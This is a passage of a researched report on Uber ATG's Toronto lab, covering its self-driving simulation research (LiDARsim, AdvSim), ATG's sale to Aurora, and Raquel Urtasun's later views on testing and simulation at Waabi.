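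Manivasagam, Wang and colleagues (2020) built the scenes in *LiDARsim* from ATG's own drives. They combined lidar scans from about three passes along each street, removed everything that moved, and turned the rest into a detailed 3D model. They also made a library of more than 25,000 objects from scans of real traffic, filling in the unseen side of each vehicle by mirroring the scanned side. The simulator then calculated where each laser pulse would land. Real lidar returned about 10 per cent fewer points than this calculation predicted, because some pulses come back too weak to measure, so the researchers trained a network to remove points realistically.

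To check the result, the researchers ran the same vehicle detector on real scans and on simulated copies of the same scenes. It found or missed the same vehicles in 94.7 per cent of cases, or 86.5 per cent when the boxes had to match more exactly. They then created 110 dangerous scenes in which a car hidden by a bus turned into the test car's lane. An improved version of the cost-volume planner succeeded in 90 per cent of them. The agreement figures come from ordinary traffic, so they don't show how closely the dangerous scenes matched reality. The object library was built around rigid objects such as vehicles, and the researchers planned to add pedestrians and cyclists later.

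Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proposed a simpler alternative to sensor simulation in *Testing the Safety of Self-driving Vehicles by Simulating Perception and Prediction*. They argued that simulating lidar, cameras, radar and ultrasonic sensors consistently was "potentially far from deployment". Companies usually avoided the problem by giving the motion planner perfect information about every object in a simulated scene. Such a test could not have exposed the Tempe failure, because the planner would have received Herzberg's correct classification and path.

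Their solution was to simulate the mistakes. A test engineer spent a few minutes sketching a scene, with a map and the paths of the road users, and a network predicted what ATG's perception software would get wrong in it. To test the method, the researchers found the scenes in which the PLT planner would crash when it used the output of real perception software, then checked how many of those crashes the simulation reproduced. Giving the planner perfect information reproduced 58 per cent of them, and the researchers' method reproduced 74 per cent. Crude random errors reproduced 93 per cent, but they also caused so many extra crashes that the test was useless for predicting real performance.

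This method seems the most relevant to Tempe of the lab's three simulation methods, because it covered pedestrians and bicyclists and let an engineer draw a person crossing anywhere. The perception software in the study missed 22 per cent of labelled pedestrians and 38 per cent of bicyclists, which gave the network many errors to learn from. But those errors came from recorded drives, so the network might not have predicted how the software would respond to a rare sight such as a person pushing a bicycle across a dark road.

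*AdvSim* (Wang, Pun and colleagues, 2021) automated the search for dangerous scenes, which neither of the other two methods did. The software took a recorded scene, changed the path of a nearby vehicle, edited the lidar data to match, and ran the complete driving system on the result. It then used the outcome to choose a more dangerous change, and repeated this dozens of times. The altered vehicle had to move in a physically possible way and could not block the path the human driver had taken, so a safe way through always existed.

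The table shows how often each system's five-second plan led to a collision.

| System | Original scenes (%) | Altered scenes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct imitation | 20.4 | 25.2 |
| Cost-volume planner | 14.5 | 42.2 |
| PLT | 12.1 | 31.6 |
| Probability-map planner | 8.5 | 32.0 |

The probability-map planner was the safest of the four on the original scenes, but small changes to one vehicle nearly quadrupled its collision rate. This shows how fragile the lab's best planner was after more than three years of work. When Wang and colleagues retrained it with altered scenes, its collision rate fell to 17.7 per cent on such scenes and fell slightly on the original ones. This is good evidence that the method finds useful training examples.

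### Recordings, simulation and road miles

These percentages are useful for comparing planners on the same test, but they can't show how often any of them would crash on a road. In the *AdvSim* tests, the software saw one second of data, made a five-second plan and followed it unchanged, whereas a real car would revise its plan many times. The results also depend heavily on the choice of scenes. Sadat and colleagues reported collisions in 1.78 per cent of the probability-map planner's plans, and Wang and colleagues reported 8.5 per cent for the same design before they altered anything. The two groups used different data, and Wang and colleagues had picked the riskiest six seconds of each drive.

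The available evidence doesn't show that any of this software reached ATG's cars, though the fleet did supply the lab with data. McBride wrote in 2019 that the lab was "on the verge of deploying" its technology, but that was a journalist's impression. ATG's cars in Pittsburgh were driving themselves again by then, and he did not say whose software they used. A year later, Manivasagam and colleagues still called the cost-volume planner a "research prototype". The papers on planning and simulation report no test in which the new software drove a real car. ATG could have used some of it without saying so, since permission to publish research didn't oblige the company to describe its fleet. But the lab's work appears to have been an attempt to make future cars safer, and there is no good reason to credit it with making ATG's existing cars safer.

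Urtasun did not think road demonstrations would show that a self-driving car was safe. When McBride was disappointed not to get a ride, she told him that a comfortable trip without interventions was "not proving anything". She was right about a single trip, and even a large test fleet can miss a rare failure. ATG's cars had driven roughly 560,000 miles on the Tempe loop before the crash.

Road evidence from far more miles is much stronger than anything in the lab's papers, because the other road users, the sensors and the injuries are all real. Waymo has published analyses of more than 100 million driverless miles, over 170 times the distance ATG had covered on the loop, and found that its cars were in far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. ATG never had a record close to that for any of its software. Even a record like Waymo's is an average, though, so it can hide weaknesses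 in rare situations.

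## What has Urtasun said about safety, before and after ATG was sold to Aurora?

At Uber, Urtasun usually described safety as a benefit that self-driving cars would bring once they worked. After she left, she talked more about how companies should test cars still in development, and some of her advice matches what the NTSB found missing at ATG. In the interviews discussed here, she did not make that connection herself or comment directly on the Tempe crash or ATG's safety culture.

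### Her statements at Uber

On 8 April 2019, a little over a year after the crash, Urtasun told the audience at a Reuters event that 1.3 million people die in car accidents every year and that Uber was "developing the technology to prevent that from happening", according to Thomson Reuters. She also said there that it was her job to make sure accidents don't happen. The subject seems to have been who would be legally liable for accidents, so she may only have meant that liability was for someone else to handle.

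Urtasun said that nothing in principle stopped a robot from doing what a human brain can do, "but we are not there yet". She said that sensors, computers and algorithms all had to improve, and that the cost and the regulations had to be right. She also thought that self-driving companies would have to collaborate, and that Uber had become more willing to do so.

Earlier that year she had told McBride, who visited her lab in February and March, that self-driving at scale, meaning affordable and safe for everyone, could be just a decade away. He asked what would happen if Uber ran out of money first. "For me, this is not necessarily a concern," she answered. Uber agreed to sell ATG less than two years later. Her caution about timing has held up better. Waymo, the largest operator of driverless cars, was still in only 11 American cities in June 2026 (Fore, 2026, *The 'AI superstar' CEO behind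 a self-driving truck unicorn*).

Both 2019 articles mention the Tempe crash, but neither quotes Urtasun on it. Perhaps nobody asked her, or she declined to answer. The NTSB was still investigating that spring, and it restricts what the companies involved can disclose about an open case. Those restrictions would explain her silence in 2019, but not her silence in the interviews she gave after the investigation ended.

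### The sale

Investors still valued ATG highly after the crash. In 2019, Toyota and the car-parts maker DENSO together invested $667 million in ATG, and SoftBank's Vision Fund invested $333 million. The deal valued ATG at $7.25 billion, including the new money, according to Debevoise (2020), the law firm that represented Toyota.

Uber announced the sale on 7 December 2020, and unusually, the seller paid the buyer. According to Uber's *Form 8-K* (2020), its notice to American securities regulators, Uber would hand ATG to Aurora, invest $400 million in Aurora, and end up with about 26 per cent of the company. Uber, ATG's other investors and the employees who moved to Aurora would together hold about 40 per cent. The companies also agreed to work together to put self-driving vehicles on Uber's ride-hailing network.

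Chapman and Hull's *Uber sells self-driving vehicle unit to Aurora* (2020) reports that the deal valued Aurora at $10 billion. At that valuation, the 40 per cent stake was worth $4 billion, which is also the value that Tech Brew's *Uber Offloads Self-Driving and Flying Taxi Units* (2020) gives for ATG, down 45 per cent from 2019. This slightly overstates ATG's price, because the stake includes the shares that Uber bought for $400 million. Without them, the figure is about $3.6 billion.

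Aurora's *Form 10-K/A* (2022) gives a much lower figure of $1.9 billion for the same purchase, which closed on 19 January 2021. Most of the difference comes from accounting. Aurora paid with 252 million common shares and 110 million preferred shares, which usually give their owners priority if a company fails. It sold similar preferred shares for cash at the same time, at a price that works out to about $9.06 each, so the preferred shares were worth $1 billion. The common shares made up the other $916 million, or about $3.63 each. If every share were valued at $9.06, the total price would be about $3.3 billion. The lower figure is therefore poor evidence that Aurora had found something wrong with ATG's technology.

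Of the $1.9 billion, Aurora attributed $1.06 billion to goodwill, mainly the value of ATG's workforce, and $545.5 million to unfinished technology. It estimated the second amount from what the technology would cost to recreate, which doesn't show whether the technology worked well or safely. Aurora had not put that technology into service by the end of 2021.

Aurora announced that ATG's people and technology would help it deliver its first product, a system for heavy trucks. Uber's reasons were mostly financial. The Associated Press (2020) reported that the company was scaling back after the pandemic had cut its revenue. Uber's chief financial officer, Nelson Chai, later mentioned the sale alongside "structurally lowering our cost base" in results quoted by Collision Repair.

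Neither company's announcement mentions Tempe. Aurora said ATG had "built a strong safety culture", 13 months after the NTSB called ATG's culture at the time of the crash inadequate. Both statements could be true, since ATG had changed a great deal since the crash. But Aurora had good reason to praise ATG, because it was justifying a large purchase.

### What happened to the Toronto lab

Aurora offered jobs to about 75 per cent of ATG's staff but to nobody in Toronto, where Urtasun had her lab, according to McIntyre (2020), in *Uber's Toronto staff won't join Aurora as part of self-driving unit's acquisition*. Uber gave the Toronto employees 60 days to apply for other jobs in the company.

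An Aurora spokesperson confirmed in BetaKit's *Toronto R&D team won't join Aurora in Uber ATG acquisition* that neither Urtasun nor anyone on her team would join the company. The spokesperson praised them but said Aurora had to be careful about where it spent money, did not plan to have an office in Canada, and preferred to "weave research into our development process" instead of having a separate research team. Urtasun did not respond to BetaKit's request for comment.

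This is some evidence that the lab did not work closely with the engineers who built ATG's cars. Aurora had presumably examined ATG closely before buying it, and it thought it could take over the self-driving programme without the Toronto researchers. ATG may still have used the researchers' code, because Aurora could have kept the code without employing the people who wrote it. Aurora could also still read the lab's published papers.

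Urtasun left Uber in about March 2021, judging by a June interview that DP Tribune (2021) republished. ATG had belonged to Aurora since January, so her job as its chief scientist had probably ended before she left. She later said she founded Waabi with people she had worked with for many years, which suggests that some of the lab's researchers went with her.

### The unfinished safety recommendation

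When Aurora bought ATG, it inherited the NTSB's recommendation that ATG finish its safety management system. ATG had estimated that the work could take years.

The NTSB has closed the recommendation, but sources conflict on when. In an interview that Aurora (2021) published on 17 June 2021, the interviewer told the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, that the board had recently closed it with the rating "Exceeds Recommended Action". Sumwalt agreed that this was rare and said only five other highway recommendations had received the rating since 2010. He credited ATG with setting up the system, promoting such systems to the rest of the industry, and learning from its mistakes. But the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* gives a closing date of 26 April 2024 and no rating.

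The earlier date seems more likely, because Sumwalt led the board and spoke of the decision as already made. The 2024 date could be a clerical error or a later update. The rating counts in ATG's favour, even though the interview appeared on the website of the company that benefited from it. But the rating concerns how ATG managed risk rather than how well its cars drove.

Aurora's *Tenacity and grit*, a tribute to ATG's technical work, adds that ATG had an experienced safety team and a framework for a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Neither of Aurora's accounts indicates that Urtasun or her lab worked on the safety management system.

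### Why she founded Waabi

Urtasun introduced Waabi in June 2021, with US$83.5 million from investors led by Khosla Ventures. She explained her reasons in *Self-driving technology needs AI as its focal point*, an interview with EPFL, the Swiss university where she earned her doctorate. She said that much of the industry's technology still came from a 2004 US Department of Defense desert race for robot cars, and that companies treated artificial intelligence as a small part of the system. She wanted to build the system around it.

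She was blunter in Khosla Ventures' *Should Self-Driving Be Rethought?*, a podcast from about 2022. She said companies were building small pieces and then putting them together, and were "never going to get there with that approach". This extended an argument she had made at Uber, but she did not say whether her criticism included ATG. Her only verdict on Uber in the EPFL interview was that she had spent "four great years" there and learned a lot from its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi.

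She also argued that a company relying on road tests has to drive millions or billions of miles because rare events are hard to find on the road. She said existing simulators couldn't replace that driving because they tested pieces of the software separately. Waabi would build a simulator that tested the whole system as if it were driving on a real road. Waabi would then use road driving "just" as validation, and could develop its technology "much more safely".

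That last claim is reasonable. Software that fails in a simulator doesn't hurt anyone, whereas ATG's road tests endangered people who had never agreed to take part. Road testing is also a slow way to learn about fatal crashes. If a system causes r deaths per mile, the chance of no deaths in n miles is about e^(−rn). The United States has roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system is at least that safe, a company would need about 3 ÷ 0.000000012 = 250 million miles without a death. A large driverless fleet can eventually drive that far, but no company can do so before its first driverless trip.

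Urtasun also told EPFL that a person who has stopped watching the road can't safely take over, so the switch to self-driving has to be complete. This is very close to the NTSB's concern about automation complacency. But she was describing passengers in a finished product. Test cars still need someone to supervise them, and that person can't safely take over either if they have stopped watching the road.

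### What she said road tests need

Urtasun made her most detailed comments on testing in *Raquel Urtasun on the challenge of getting self-driving cars road-ready* (Balakrishnan, 18 February 2022). Balakrishnan asked which public fears about self-driving tests were justified. Urtasun said she was "obviously not going to comment" on other companies' individual episodes, but that any company testing on real roads should have a safety driver, a backup system and proper safety assessments beforehand.

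She didn't mention Tempe, so this shouldn't be read as her account of what went wrong there, but each of the three safeguards can be compared with what the NTSB found.

ATG had a safety driver in Tempe, so it would have met the first requirement. The NTSB criticized ATG for rarely checking what its operators were doing and for having removed the second person from the car, as Heavy Duty Trucking also reported. Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, was using two people per car when Fortune (2019) covered the NTSB's findings. Urtasun's rule would have been more useful if it had covered how a company keeps its safety drivers attentive.

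The backup system is the closest match. ATG had switched off Volvo's emergency braking without fully replacing it, which the NTSB said "removed a layer of safety redundancy". Urtasun did not explain what she meant by a backup, and she may have meant spare computers or brakes. But her description would also fit a second system that could stop the car for a pedestrian, which ATG didn't have.

Her third requirement also fits, since the NTSB named inadequate risk assessment as a contributing factor. She left out safety culture, which the NTSB considered the underlying problem. A company can carry out all the right assessments and still ignore them when it is in a hurry. She came nearest to this subject in the EPFL interview, when she promised, as the head of almost any company would, that Waabi would not compromise on safety to reach the market faster.

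### Regulators and perfection

Urtasun told Balakrishnan that regulators lacked the tools to make informed decisions and had to "rely a lot on what the competitors say". The NTSB has a similar complaint. According to Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, it considers developers' voluntary safety reports of very limited benefit and rated as unacceptable the federal regulator's responses to its recommendations on those reports.

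Urtasun suggested simulation as an objective way to compare companies' systems, while the NTSB wanted experts to review each developer's plans for managing risk. Regulators probably need both, because a simulator might have exposed ATG's faulty predictions but could not have revealed that an operator was watching television.

She also argued that people expect perfection from machines, although some crashes are unavoidable even for the best driver. She said that machines make different mistakes from humans, and that some look stupid because a person would never make them. A self-driving car could therefore be much safer than a human driver and still have some embarrassing crashes.

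This is a good argument against demanding zero deaths, but it would not excuse the Tempe crash, because an attentive human driver would probably have done better than ATG's car. The argument also depends on reliable numbers, and Urtasun's were sometimes imprecise. She put annual road deaths at 1.3 million in 2019, but later at "nearly two million" in the EPFL interview and two million on the podcast. The World Health Organization estimated 1.35 million for 2016 and 1.19 million for 2021.

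### Can a company's own simulator show that its vehicles are safe?

Balakrishnan interviewed Urtasun on a podcast just after Waabi unveiled its simulator, Waabi World. The simulator could leave out whatever its makers failed to imagine. Urtasun acknowledged this difficulty and talked about debris in unfamiliar shapes and ordinary conditions that become dangerous in combination.

Part of her answer was to limit where the vehicles drive. A company starts on a few types of road, where some things never happen, and matches the statistics of its simulator to the statistics of those roads. It can then estimate the risk of putting the technology there. She didn't give a formula, but the simplest version would be:

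risk per mile = f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + f₃p₃ + …

Each f is how often a situation occurs per mile, and each p is the fraction of those times that the self-driving car crashes. If debris appears once every 10,000 miles and the car hits it once in every 1,000 encounters, debris adds one crash per 10 million miles.

The weakness is that a situation nobody has included adds nothing to the formula's total, however dangerous it is. ATG's software could not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk. If its simulator had also left out jaywalkers, the calculation would have put the risk of hitting one at zero. Urtasun's lab searched automatically for dangerous situations in *AdvSim*, but such a search can find only the situations that its allowed changes can produce.

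Waabi also has a conflict of interest, because it sells self-driving technology and benefits if its simulator gives a good result. Urtasun complained that regulators had to trust what companies told them, but a regulator that accepted Waabi's simulator without checking it would still be trusting a company. She said she had no contract with any government and was only proposing the idea.

Her best reply was that a company can check its simulator against reality. It can run the same drive on a real road and in a simulated copy of that road, then "see whether our system does the same thing". If it does, the company has evidence that the simulator is realistic enough to guide decisions about road testing and, later, about removing the driver.

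This is a real test, and an outside body could run it if Waabi gave it access. But it works best for ordinary driving, since nobody can safely collect many real examples of a child running in front of a truck. Agreement in normal traffic doesn't guarantee it in an emergency. Closed-course tests with dummies could fill some of that gap, ideally with scenes Waabi hadn't chosen. Urtasun also said the industry had been poor at transparency and promised that Waabi would be better. Letting outsiders design the tests would be a good way to keep that promise.

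### Waabi in late 2026

Waabi chose to start with trucks because highways are easier to automate than cities and there is a shortage of drivers. It has raised more than $1 billion since 2021, according to Fore, and is road-testing trucks with Volvo. In 2026 it raised $750 million in a single round and partnered with Uber on robotaxis, so Urtasun is again working with the company that sold her old unit.

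Waabi's chief operating officer, Lior Ron, said in September 2026 that the company's driving system was ready to deploy "today", according to BetaKit's *Waabi COO says company's autonomous trucks are ready for deployment* (2026). Volvo still had to finish validating the truck, which Ron expected it to do by the end of the year. He predicted a launch in Texas by early 2027, expansion across the southern United States by the end of 2027, and full deployment in North America within four to five years.

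Ron supported this by saying that other drivers cut the truck off and that it "smoothly navigates all of that". Urtasun had told McBride in 2019 that a comfortable ride without interventions proves nothing, and her standard is the better one. Ron's description can't replace crash rates, comparisons of simulated and real drives, or an outside review of Waabi's safety case.

Aurora reached the market first, and by September 2026 it was running driverless trucks commercially and planning for 30,000 of them by 2030. That weakens Urtasun's prediction that the rest of the industry would never succeed. But Aurora's software has changed since she made the prediction, and a commercial service in some places is still far from self-driving everywhere.
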